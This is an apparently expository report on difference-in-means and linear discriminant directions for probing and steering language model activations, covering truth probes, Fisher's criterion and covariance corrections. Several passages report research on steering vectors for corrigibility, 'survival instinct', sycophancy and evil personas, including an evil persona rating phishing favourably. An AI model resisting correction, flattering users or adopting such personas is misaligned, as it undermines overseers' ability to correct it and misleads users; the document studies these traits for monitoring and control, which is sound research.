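# Difference-in-means and linear discriminant directions for finding recurring patterns in neural network activations

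## Comparing groups of activations: the basic ideas

Difference-in-means directions and linear discriminant directions summarise how a neural network's internal states differ between two groups of inputs. For example, a researcher might run a language model on a few hundred true statements and a few hundred false ones, and store the numbers it computes along the way. The researcher then looks for a direction in the space of those numbers with the true statements towards one end and the false ones towards the other. Such a direction can serve as a detector, and many researchers also add it to the model's internal state to change what the model writes. Clustering is a related method that finds groups in the numbers when nobody has sorted the inputs beforehand. The arithmetic is short and mostly old, but researchers dispute how much these directions reveal about the network.

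### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a number from a fixed vocabulary and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives an example in which the word "cat" becomes token 1777, whose vector begins with 0.41. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

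Each layer adds to the token's vector instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its individual coordinates are not special, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. This is a good reason to look for directions rather than inspect the coordinates one at a time.

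In this report, an activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one input, or for one token of it. The researcher must therefore choose a layer and a token position. The last token is a common choice because only its activation can depend on the whole text. For example, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses the residual stream at the last token, at a layer slightly below the middle of each of three recent models.

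### Sorting the inputs

The simplest groups come from data that people have already labeled. Sadeghi and Becker use true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that models are prone to answer falsely, and 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. But the groups may also differ in ways other than the label, called confounds. If the positive reviews were shorter, for example, a direction that separated them from the negative ones might reflect length rather than sentiment.

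Contrast pairs are an attempt to remove confounds. Each pair consists of two inputs meant to differ in only one property, though the match is rarely perfect. For example, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) pairs statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" with their negations, which have the opposite truth value but also contain the word "not". The paper includes true and false statements of both forms, so that the word is associated with neither label.

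Labels can also come from the model's own answers. Sadeghi and Becker asked each model 4,000 quiz questions, collected one answer made of the most probable tokens and five randomly sampled ones, and grouped the questions by whether any of the six answers was correct. The same question can therefore be in different groups for different models. They caution that the label records whether the model reaches a correct answer under this test, which is a weaker claim than that the model knows the fact.

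### Eight points in the plane

Suppose that activations had only two coordinates, and that a researcher had recorded four inputs with some property and four without it.

| Group | Activations | Scores along (1, 0) | Scores along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property absent | (0, 0), (2, 0), (4, 4), (6, 4) | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0, 2, 0, 2 |
| Property present | (3, 0), (5, 0), (7, 4), (9, 4) | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3, 5, 3, 5 |

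Averaging each coordinate gives a group mean of (3, 2) where the property is absent and (6, 2) where it is present. Subtracting the first mean from the second gives the difference in means, δ = (3, 0). Dividing δ by its length gives the direction (1, 0).

The within-class covariance, Σ, describes how the points scatter around their own group's mean. Subtracting that mean leaves the same four deviations in both groups: (−3, −2), (−1, −2), (1, 2) and (3, 2). In these deviations, the square of the first coordinate averages 5, the square of the second averages 4, and the product of the two averages 4, so Σ is the matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). The off-diagonal 4 means that the coordinates rise and fall together within each group. The second coordinate might stand for sentence length, which averages 2 in both groups and so is unrelated to the property here, but still affects the first coordinate.

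Projecting a point onto a direction means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results, which gives a single score. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the label from such a score, usually by comparing it with a threshold. The scores along (1, 0) overlap, and a threshold halfway between the means, at 4.5, misclassifies one point in each group. AUROC measures this overlap without a threshold, as the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Along (1, 0), 13 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.81. Along (1, −1), the direction of Σ⁻¹δ for these points, the AUROC is 1 because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the scatter that both groups share.

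Steering means adding a vector to activations while the model runs. Adding δ to the four points without the property moves them exactly onto the four points with it. Adding (3, −3), a step along the better detector, moves (2, 0) to (5, −3), where neither group has any points. So even in this small example, the direction that best detects the property is not the one that turns one group into the other. Whether a real model's output would change accordingly depends on what the later layers do with the altered vector.

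One can also train the probe instead of computing it from means and covariances. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) compares the difference in means between 50 positive and 50 negative samples with the weights of a linear classifier trained on the same kind of data to minimise prediction error.

### The common procedure

In most studies, the researcher chooses the groups, records activations at a chosen layer and token, computes a direction, tests it on held-out data, and then intervenes on the model. Marks and Tegmark followed all of these steps with the LLaMA-2 models. Those models are now old and the results are of historical interest, but the steps have changed little.

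Marks and Tegmark built their groups from simple statements written to fixed templates, about which city lies in which country, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. They chose where in the network to look by patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. The prompt contained a few statements marked TRUE or FALSE, then a statement that Chicago is in Canada, which the model had to mark. They ran the same text with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and stored every activation. They then reran the Chicago version many times, each time swapping in one stored activation, and measured how far the balance between TRUE and FALSE shifted. Activations above the end of the statement had a strong effect, and they collected the activations for their groups from above the closing full stop, at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

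*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a broader search, which computes a mean difference at every layer and token position and keeps one candidate, often the one whose intervention has the strongest or most interpretable effect. Such a search can make the chosen candidate look better than it is, so the final test needs fresh data. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by fixing the layer in advance. When they later tested ten depths, the AUROC at their chosen layer, averaged over concepts, was within 0.004 of the best in every model.

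Marks and Tegmark computed each direction on a random 80% of a dataset, then tested it on the remaining 20% and on entire datasets about other topics. In the two larger models, directions from number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish translation statements. Shared wording is unlikely to explain this, but the directions could still have separated probable from improbable text, since true sentences are often more probable. As a control, they trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did worse than chance on some of the true/false datasets, particularly where the true statements were less probable than the false ones, so probability alone does not explain the result.

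For the intervention, they added the direction to the activations of false translation statements, scaled so that the probe would score the average false statement like the average true one. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference from the city statements reached 0.77, but the mean difference from the likely/unlikely control, a poor classifier of truth, reached 0.70. Marks and Tegmark suspect this is because truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95) in the translation statements, though they also list the result among those they could not explain. A successful intervention is good evidence that a direction affects the answer, but much weaker evidence of what the direction represents.

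Pushing activations far enough along almost any direction will change the model's output. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare directions using pushes that produce equal side effects, measured as the average shift in the model's next-token predictions on neutral text.

### What counts as recurring

A difference recurs if it reappears in new samples, other datasets or other models, and the mean alone cannot show that it recurs even across samples. If we pair each point in the table with the one directly below it, (0, 0) with (3, 0) and so on, all four differences equal (3, 0). If we pair them in reverse order, the differences are (9, 4), (5, 4), (1, −4) and (−3, −4). Their average is still (3, 0), but no single pair has that difference. Braun measures how closely the differences agree by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Across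 36 datasets of assistant behaviours, he found that steering a Llama 2 chat model was more reliable where the differences within pairs agreed more closely. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) studies the same question with a wider set of measures, including the size of the mean difference relative to the variance within the groups.

A direction that separates two groups of activations in one dataset may not separate them the same way in another. Marks and Tegmark found that in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions, so a probe fitted to one set would have tended to label true statements in the other as false, and false ones as true. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both sets separated along a common direction.

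Comparing activations across models takes an extra step, because two models' activation spaces have different coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between the spaces on neutral text, without using examples of the concept, and then used the map to transfer probes from one model to the other. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes.

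### Where the methods come from

In *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, Fisher (1936) used the sepal and petal lengths and widths of 150 irises, 50 from each of three species. Mardia (2023) recounts in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI* that Fisher looked for the weighted sum of the four measurements that makes the gap between two species' means largest relative to the standard deviation within species. This method is called linear discriminant analysis (LDA). When Mardia applied the later three-species version to the same data, one weighted sum misclassified only two of the 150 flowers, though the weights had been calculated from those same 150 flowers. In *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements*, Fisher (1938) recommended the method for telling apart any chosen classes, such as the two sexes or plants with more and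 less desirable offspring. Fisher had many more flowers than measurements, whereas researchers who study language models usually have thousands of coordinates and fewer examples than coordinates.

The other precursor is the arithmetic of word vectors. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, noticed that the difference between the vectors for "apple" and "apples" is close to that between "car" and "cars", and that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Using such offsets, they correctly answered almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical analogy questions, where guessing would get a small fraction of one percent. Later work supports the finding only in part. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020) reports that offsets for the same relation are about as far from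 parallel as those of randomly sampled words, although the groups of words remain linearly separable. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, judge the standard test flawed but still find real regularities in several sets of word vectors. From 2023, researchers applied the subtraction to activations inside language models. According to Sadeghi and Becker, Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations of a single pair of prompts, while Rimsky and colleagues used what amounts to the difference in means, in a method they named contrastive activation addition.

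### Concepts as directions

These methods are based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out that the phrase can mean more than one thing, and they give it two formal definitions. One is in terms of output words, which they connect to probing, and the other is in terms of input sentences, which they connect to steering. Measuring lengths and angles by a rule suited to the structure of language, instead of the usual rule, unifies the two definitions.

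Braun distinguishes a weak claim, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong claim, that nearly all of them are. Ideally, a feature's direction would be the same in every context, distance along it would encode the feature's strength, and it would be at right angles to the directions of other features, so that changing one feature would leave the others unchanged. Features might be expected to take roughly this form because networks consist largely of linear operations and rescale their activations between layers, which favours information that does not depend on a vector's length. Researchers have also used probes and interventions to find usable directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal. Against the strong claim, Braun cites experiments on small recurrent networks in which different distances along one axis represented different classes rather than different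 strengths of one feature. He also cites work suggesting that networks hold more features than they have dimensions, in which case the directions cannot all be at right angles. He concludes that the strong claim is almost certainly false for transformers, while the weak one has plenty of support.

The weak version does not specify which direction corresponds to a given concept, or whether a computed direction corresponds to any concept. Some researchers hold that the difference between the group means is the feature's direction. Others reply that this difference is misleading unless corrected for the covariance within the groups. Still others argue that labels impose the researcher's categories on the network, and that researchers should instead find the groups in the activations with a clustering method such as k-means. Sceptics of all these methods answer that a direction can separate two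 groups well without matching how the model itself represents the difference between them.

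## The view that the difference of means is the feature's direction

On this view, the difference between group means measures what the network adds to an activation when a property is present. If the network represents a statement as true by adding a fixed vector to the activation, the average activation for true statements should differ from the average for false ones by exactly that vector. This conclusion depends on the assumptions of a simple model of how activations arise.

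### The shift model

Suppose that every activation x is the sum of three parts:

x = b + yθ + u

Here b is a baseline shared by all inputs. The label y is 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent, and θ is the feature vector that the network adds when y = 1. The term u contains everything else that varies between inputs, such as topic, length and wording.

In the group with the property, y is always 1, so the mean activation is b + θ + ū₁, where ū₁ is that group's average of u. In the other group y is always 0, and the mean is b + ū₀. Subtracting the second mean from the first removes the baseline:

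δ = θ + (ū₁ − ū₀)

If u is unrelated to the label, the two averages approach the same value as the groups grow, so the bracket shrinks towards zero and δ approaches θ. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so four times as many inputs halve it.

This derivation does not require u to be small, to follow a bell curve or to be at right angles to θ. In the eight-point example, the unrelated variation moves some points further than the property does, but subtracting the means still gives (3, 0) because the same four deviations occur in both groups. In Marks and Tegmark's version, the labels are −1 and 1, so the group means are −θ and θ. Their difference is 2θ, which has the same direction as θ.

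### What the model assumes

This view requires the property to add the same vector to every input's activation. If the vector varies, δ is an average of the different vectors. Suppose that truth adds (4, 0) to the activations of statements about cities and (0, 4) to those of statements about numbers. A dataset with equal amounts of both gives δ = (2, 2), which is not the direction the network uses for either kind of statement.

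The groups must also be balanced, meaning that other properties are equally common in both. They can differ in size, because the mean of 100 inputs and the mean of 900 are both unbiased estimates of their own group's average. Suppose that 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones mention food, and that mentioning food adds a vector φ. Then δ = θ + 0.2φ. If φ is five times as long as θ, food contributes as much to δ as sentiment does. Collecting more reviews with the same imbalance makes the estimate of δ more precise but doesn't remove food's contribution. Cases like this are the sceptics' main evidence.

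The remaining condition is that u has the same average in both groups. Proponents usually state a stronger condition, that the label is independent of the other properties. For example, u could vary more among false statements than among true ones without biasing δ, as long as its average is the same in both.

Marks and Tegmark took care to meet these conditions. For false statements about cities, they drew the wrong country with probability equal to its frequency in the true statements, so that sentences ending in "China" would not be mostly true. They also built statements of the form "both this and that". To make half of these true, they drew the two parts independently and made each true with probability 1/√2, about 0.71.

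### Why contrast pairs help

Contrast pairs secure much of this balance by construction. Under the shift model, the difference within pair i is

xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻ = θ + (uᵢ⁺ − uᵢ⁻)

If both members of a pair share a topic and a length, the parts of u that come from topic and length cancel within the pair. The parts that differ between the members remain, but they average out over many pairs unless they change systematically with the property. With unmatched groups, even the topic and length parts cancel only on average, over many inputs.

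Averaging over n pairs gives the difference in means again, because a sum of differences is a difference of sums:

(1/n) Σ(xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻) = (1/n) Σxᵢ⁺ − (1/n) Σxᵢ⁻ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ = δ

Shuffling the partners would therefore leave δ unchanged. Pairing helps only because the chosen inputs put each topic into both groups.

Some researchers normalise each difference before averaging. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, derive this variant from a statistical model. They treat the directions of the paired differences as random draws from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere, centred on the concept's true direction. The maximum-likelihood estimate of that centre is the direction of the sum of the differences after each is scaled to length 1. In a second version, they measure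 length in a way that accounts for the spread of the model's token vectors.

Normalising the differences gives each pair equal weight, whereas the plain average gives more weight to pairs with longer differences. Normalising also makes the result depend on how the points are paired. For example, if we pair the eight points in reverse order, the normalised sum points about 29 degrees away from (3, 0).

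In practice the choice seems to matter little. Nguyen and Leng computed directions for truthfulness from six questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and directions for utility from 20 to 1,000 pairs of scenarios. In Llama 2 chat models, both normalised versions pointed almost the same way as the plain mean difference, especially from the middle layers onwards. The normalised method beat principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, on several question-answering benchmarks. Those comparisons did not include the plain mean difference, so they don't show whether normalising improves on it.

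### A case where the cancellation is exact

With natural text, a researcher can only hope that the unrelated variation averages out. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) study prompts for which they can prove that it does. A typical prompt says that a conference runs between January 13 and March 13, and that this is as long as the time between May 13 and a month that the model must supply. If the three given months are A, B and C, the model has to add the gap, B − A, to C, which gives July in this example. With twelve choices for each month, there are 1,728 combinations, and the researchers ran all of them.

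They then split each activation at the last token into an overall mean, a part for each month separately, a part for each pair of months, and a part for all three together. To change the gap the model uses, they took the part for the pair A and B and averaged it over all prompts with the same gap. They proved that this average equals the mean activation of those prompts minus the overall mean. Replacing the average for a two-month gap with the average for a five-month gap is therefore ordinary difference-in-means steering.

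The proof depends on the complete design. Among the prompts with a gap of two months, A takes each of its twelve values equally often, and so do B and C. The parts for the individual months therefore average to zero, and by similar reasoning so do the parts for the other combinations. The shift model assumes this balance, but here it follows from counting the prompts.

Steering with the gap vectors also changed the answers, and in Llama-3.1-8B it worked best at layers 15 to 17. From layer 18, steering worked better with vectors for the final answer, which were computed in the same way from prompts that share an answer. Arora and colleagues also found equally clean structure for the differences C − B and A − C, which the task does not need, and removing it barely affected accuracy. A clean set of group means can therefore reflect information that the model computes but does not use.

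This experiment also shows a limit of using one vector per feature. If adding a fixed θ lengthened every gap by one month, adding it twelve times would have to return to the starting point, which is possible only if θ is zero. No single direction can therefore represent the gap as a whole, although a subtraction can give the right shift between two particular gaps.

### Why a trained classifier can miss the feature

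Another way to look for the feature is to train a probe, usually with logistic regression, which adjusts the probe's weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Marks and Tegmark argue that this can give the wrong direction even when the data contain no confound, if a second feature varies independently of truth and its direction is not at right angles to θ.

The eight points fit this description. Each is a sum of up to three vectors: (3, 0) if the property is present, (4, 4) if a second feature is present, and (2, 0) for some minor variation. The second feature occurs in half of each group, and its direction is 45 degrees from θ. When a straight line can separate the groups, logistic regression without a penalty on its weights converges to the direction that leaves the widest gap between them. Here that direction is (1, −1), along which the second feature scores 4 − 4 = 0.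 Because the second feature doesn't affect its score, the classifier is an excellent detector, but its weights are 45 degrees from the vector that the property adds. Subtracting the group means gives (3, 0) because the second feature is equally common in both groups.

A larger sample would not remove the tilt. Marks and Tegmark prove that if both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data converges to the linear discriminant direction, Σ⁻¹δ. This matches the direction of δ only in special cases, such as when the scatter is the same in every direction. They also suspect that overlapping features are typical of large networks.

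The argument does not show that δ is the better classifier, and Marks and Tegmark do not claim that it does. Their method, mass-mean probing, uses Σ⁻¹δ to classify new data of the same kind as the training data. They use plain δ for other kinds of data, and as their candidate for the direction along which the model represents truth. Theorems about worst-case editing also favour δ, under separate assumptions.

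### The LLaMA-2 truth experiments

The best-known evidence for this view comes from the same paper's experiments on the LLaMA-2 models of 2023. Marks and Tegmark tested their probes on template statements about cities, translations and number comparisons, and on three messier collections from earlier work, the largest with 31,960 statements. On average, across datasets a probe had not been trained on, mean-difference probes were about as accurate as logistic regression in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models and less accurate in the 7-billion one, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer the difference of means. In the first version of their paper, Marks and Tegmark claimed that mean-difference probes generalise better than logistic regression, but in the final version they claim only that they generalise about as well.

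The interventions gave a stronger reason. The measure is the normalised indirect effect. Let P be the model's average probability of answering TRUE minus its average probability of answering FALSE. For false statements pushed towards truth, the effect is

(P for false statements after the push − P for false statements) / (P for true statements − P for false statements)

so 0 means no effect and 1 a full switch. For true statements pushed the other way, the two kinds of statement trade places in the formula. All the test statements were Spanish translations. In each cell below, the mean difference comes first and logistic regression second.

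| Data used to find the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 / 0.13 | 0.90 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.89 / 0.99 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 / 0.33 | 0.97 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.95 / 1.00 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 / 0.28 | 0.79 / 0.27 | 0.67 / 0.61 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.53 / 0.13 | 0.66 / 0.54 | 1.03 / 1.02 |
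| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 / 0.05 | 0.54 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.18 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

In the four rows about truth, the mean difference scores higher in 14 of the 16 comparisons, but nearly all of its advantage is in the smaller model. Averaged over those rows, it scores 0.72 against the other method's 0.24 in the 13B model, and 0.83 against 0.79 in the 70B model.

The pushes also differed in size because Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector to fit its own probe. The scaled vector is δ itself for the mean difference, but for any other set of weights it is the part of δ that lies along those weights, which is shorter. In the eight-point example, the logistic regression push would be (1.5, −1.5), which has length 2.1, compared with 3 for δ. Part of the gap in the 13B model may therefore come from weaker pushes along the logistic regression direction, and researchers have since tried to compare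 the methods more evenly.

The last row, from the control text with likely and unlikely endings, weakens the case that these scores show δ is the truth direction. In the 13B model, the mean difference from this text worked both ways, at 0.70 and 0.54. In the 70B model, it scored 0.68 from false to true, higher than three of the four directions computed from statements about truth, but only 0.27 from true to false. The correlation between truth and probability in the translation statements cannot fully explain these results, because logistic regression on the control text had hardly any effect in the 13B model.

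One plausible explanation is that a mean difference keeps everything that differs on average between the groups, while logistic regression keeps only what helps it classify. The mean difference is then more likely to include something that later layers use, but also things unrelated to the intended concept. Another result in the table is also unexplained. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones made the probes more accurate on translations, yet in the 13B model it cut the mean difference's effect from 0.71 to 0.26.

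*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why a network might develop a truth direction. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false, so the truth of the text so far helps predict what comes next. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps, and much later learned to separate true from false along a linear boundary. Experiments in pretrained language models supported this pattern. This makes the shift model's θ more believable for truth, although a linear boundary can arise without a constant added vector.

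### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023, often cited under the lead author's other surname, Rimsky) applied the subtraction to behaviour instead of facts in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Each contrast pair is two copies of a multiple-choice question, one followed by "A" and the other by "B". In one example, the model is told that its developers would like it to use more slang, and is asked whether it consents. Yes counts as corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, and no counts as the opposite. The researchers recorded the activation at the answer letter, averaged the differences over all the pairs for a behaviour, and added the result at every token after the user's prompt.

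The two copies differ by a single token, about as close a match as text allows. But that token is a letter, and the activations also always separated by letter. If the corrigible answer were always "A", the mean difference would include whatever distinguishes "A" from "B". If it is "A" in half of the questions, the letter's contribution has opposite signs in the two halves and cancels out. Separation by behaviour appeared about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal, it appeared suddenly, at layer 10 of the 7-billion-parameter chat model.

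The method changed most of the seven behaviours they tested. The scores are the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter chat model gave the answer matching the behaviour, over 50 held-out questions. Adding the corrigibility vector raised the score from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the score to 0.45. Adding the survival instinct vector raised the score from 0.35 to 0.63, and subtracting it lowered the score to 0.28. The exception was sycophancy, which fell from 0.63 to 0.60 when they added its vector and to 0.56 when they subtracted it. They nevertheless describe the method as consistently effective for every behaviour.

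Free-form answers are a harder test, because the vectors were derived from single-letter answers. When GPT-4 rated free-form answers from the 7-billion-parameter model, adding the sycophancy vector roughly doubled the average rating, though from a very low level. Ratings for refusal did not change. Larger multiples of a vector made the text worse, so the researchers used only a limited range of multiples. At ordinary strength, the vectors usually did little harm. On a test of general knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63, and the worst vector reduced this to 0.57.

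Two further tests suggest that these vectors match something the model already had. Vectors computed in the base model, before its training as a chat assistant, also steered the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15. And a vector from layer 13 worked at other layers too, sometimes better than at its own, until its effect dropped sharply around layer 17. An accident of one layer's activations would be unlikely to carry over to other layers. One would expect this pattern if the network writes something into the residual stream early on and reads it in the middle layers.

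### Persona vectors

In a prominent recent use of the method, Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues studied character traits that can appear in a chat model without warning, such as flattering users. According to The Decoder, they compared a model's activations when it displays a trait with those when it does not, and tested the approach on open models including Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A diagram in *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, an article about the work, contrasts "evil" with "helpful" responses to questions about the treatment of animals.

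The groups here consist of whole responses. This avoids the artificial format of a single letter but gives up some control, since evil and helpful answers to the same question also differ in vocabulary, tone and probably length. Using the shift model then means assuming that these differences average out over many questions, or accepting them as part of the trait. *Persona vectors* reports directions for evil, sycophancy and the tendency to hallucinate (make things up). The researchers used them to monitor changes in the assistant's personality during use, and to predict and control the changes that further training causes.

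Later work suggests that such a vector averages over several things. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows the vectors through pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. They change most early on but keep shifting throughout, and different vectors correspond to recognisably different versions of the persona. To see what "evil" covers, the researchers sorted the model's responses into four categories from psychology: evil as a means to an end, retaliation for a threatened ego, harm in the name of ideals, and sadism. Retaliation and idealism were rare, while sadism grew early in the persona's development. If each kind of evil has its own effect on the activations, the mean difference depends on the mix of kinds in the responses, just as it depended on the mix of statements about cities and numbers.

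The labels that match a direction can also change with the persona a model adopts. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a direction, found by Gilg and colleagues, that encodes how much a model likes a task. When the model acts as its usual assistant, creative writing scores high on this direction and writing a phishing email scores low, but phishing scores high when the model plays an evil persona. The paper also reports that Lampinen and colleagues found a single direction that tracks what the current persona treats as true. Both findings fit the shift model with the same θ across personas if y stands for the persona's own judgement. But a researcher who labels statements by whether they are factually true would measure that θ correctly only when the persona's judgements agree with those labels.

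## The view that the direction must be corrected for covariance

Projecting activations onto δ can be a poor way to detect a property, even if δ is exactly what a network adds when the property is present, because the score also includes everything else that varies along δ. Supporters of linear discriminant analysis therefore judge a direction by Fisher's standard, the gap between the groups relative to the scatter within them. The direction w = Σ⁻¹δ does best by this standard.

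### Fisher's criterion

Take any direction v and score each activation x by its projection, v·x. The average scores of the two groups then differ by v·δ, and the variance of the scores within a group is vᵀΣv. If the groups scatter differently, Σ is the average of their two covariance matrices. Fisher's criterion is the ratio

J(v) = (v·δ)² / (vᵀΣv)

The numerator is the variance between the groups, up to a constant factor that depends only on their sizes. Doubling v multiplies the numerator and the denominator by four, so J depends only on the direction of v. For the eight points, J is 9/5 = 1.8 along (1, 0) and 9/1 = 9 along (1, −1).

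At the maximum, the derivative of J with respect to v is zero. The derivative is also zero wherever v·δ = 0, but there J is at its minimum. Everywhere else, a zero derivative requires

(vᵀΣv) δ = (v·δ) Σv

Both brackets are single numbers, so Σv must be a multiple of δ. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ shows that v is a multiple of Σ⁻¹δ, which is w. The largest possible value of J is δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, and its square root is the number of standard deviations between the group means along w. For the eight points, w is (3, −3) and the means are 3 standard deviations apart. The calculation requires Σ to be invertible. An estimate of Σ from fewer examples than coordinates is never invertible, so researchers usually apply shrinkage first.

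The shift model gives a second interpretation of the same result. Many weighted sums of the coordinates rise by exactly 1 when the property is present. The one that varies least for other reasons has weights proportional to w.

Fisher's criterion uses only the means and covariances, so nothing so far requires the activations to be Gaussian (bell-shaped). *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026), which compares five ways of estimating a concept's directions from labeled data, describes linear discriminant analysis as a classifier that assumes Gaussian groups with the same covariance. That assumption affects whether w is the best possible classifier.

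### A channel with no signal and the largest weight

The best-known illustration comes from brain imaging, where researchers train classifiers on recordings from many channels, such as electrodes on the scalp. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) begins with a simple case in which one channel records a signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly. The weights are 1 and −1, so the second channel's weight is as large as the first's even though it contains none of the signal of interest.

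Their numerical example has two Gaussian groups with means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). Both groups have the covariance matrix with rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). The difference in means is δ = (3, 0). The determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so

Σ⁻¹δ = (1/0.063) × (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3) ≈ (7.1, 14.3)

This is proportional to (1, 2). The second channel has twice the weight of the first, even though its average is the same in both groups.

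| Direction | Gap between means | Standard deviation within groups | Separation in standard deviations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), along δ | 3 | 1.01 | 2.97 | 93% |
| (0, 1), second channel only | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 50% |
| (1, 2), along w | 3 | 0.65 | 4.63 | 99% |

The accuracies assume groups of equal size and a threshold halfway between the means. Each accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the distance from either mean to the threshold, measured in standard deviations. This distance is 1.485 for δ and 2.315 for w, so switching from δ to w reduces the error rate from about one in fifteen to about one in a hundred.

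The weight of 2 comes from how the channels vary together. Within a group, when the second channel is one unit above its average, the first is on average two units below its own, because −0.30/0.15 = −2. Adding twice the second channel cancels this predictable part of the first channel's noise. This reduces the variance from 1.02 to 0.42 and leaves the gap between the means at 3.

Haufe and colleagues chose the covariance to produce these weights, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often. They warn that a surgeon who used classifier weights to decide where to cut might remove tissue unrelated to a brain function and miss the tissue that supports it. A researcher could make the same mistake with a language model by assuming that the largest weights in a probe show where the model stores a concept.

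The correction depends on the covariance of the training data. Suppose that new data have the same means, but that the two channels now rise and fall together, with a covariance of +0.30 instead of −0.30. Adding twice the second channel then increases the noise, and the accuracy along (1, 2) falls from 99% to 81%. Along δ it stays at 93%. This is a reason to prefer w for data like the training data and to be more careful elsewhere. Marks and Tegmark likewise used Σ⁻¹δ for data like the training data and δ for other data. For data with the same signal but different noise, Haufe and colleagues also suggest keeping the old estimate of how the signal appears and recomputing the weights from the new covariance.

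### When no classifier can do better

If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, w is Bayes-optimal: with a suitable threshold, no other classifier, linear or not, makes fewer errors on average. To see why, compare the probability that an activation x came from each group. The logarithm of a Gaussian density with mean μ is a constant minus ½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ). Subtracting one group's expression from the other's removes the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x, because both groups have the same Σ. If π⁺ and π⁻ are the proportions of inputs with and without the property, the result is

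log(P(present | x) / P(absent | x)) = w·x − ½ w·(μ⁺ + μ⁻) + log(π⁺/π⁻)

Only the first term depends on x, so the score w·x contains all the information in the activation about the label. Unequal group sizes change the threshold but not the direction.

If the covariances differ, the squared terms no longer cancel and the best boundary is curved. If the groups are not Gaussian, w still maximises Fisher's ratio, but another classifier may make fewer errors. For example, activations for statements on several topics could form several clusters instead of one bell curve.

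The same equation explains Marks and Tegmark's result that logistic regression converges to w under these conditions. Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of the label are β·x + c, and with unlimited data the best possible fit is one that matches the true probabilities. Here the true log-odds have the assumed form with β = w, so the fitted β converges to w in both direction and length. For other distributions, logistic regression can converge to a different direction.

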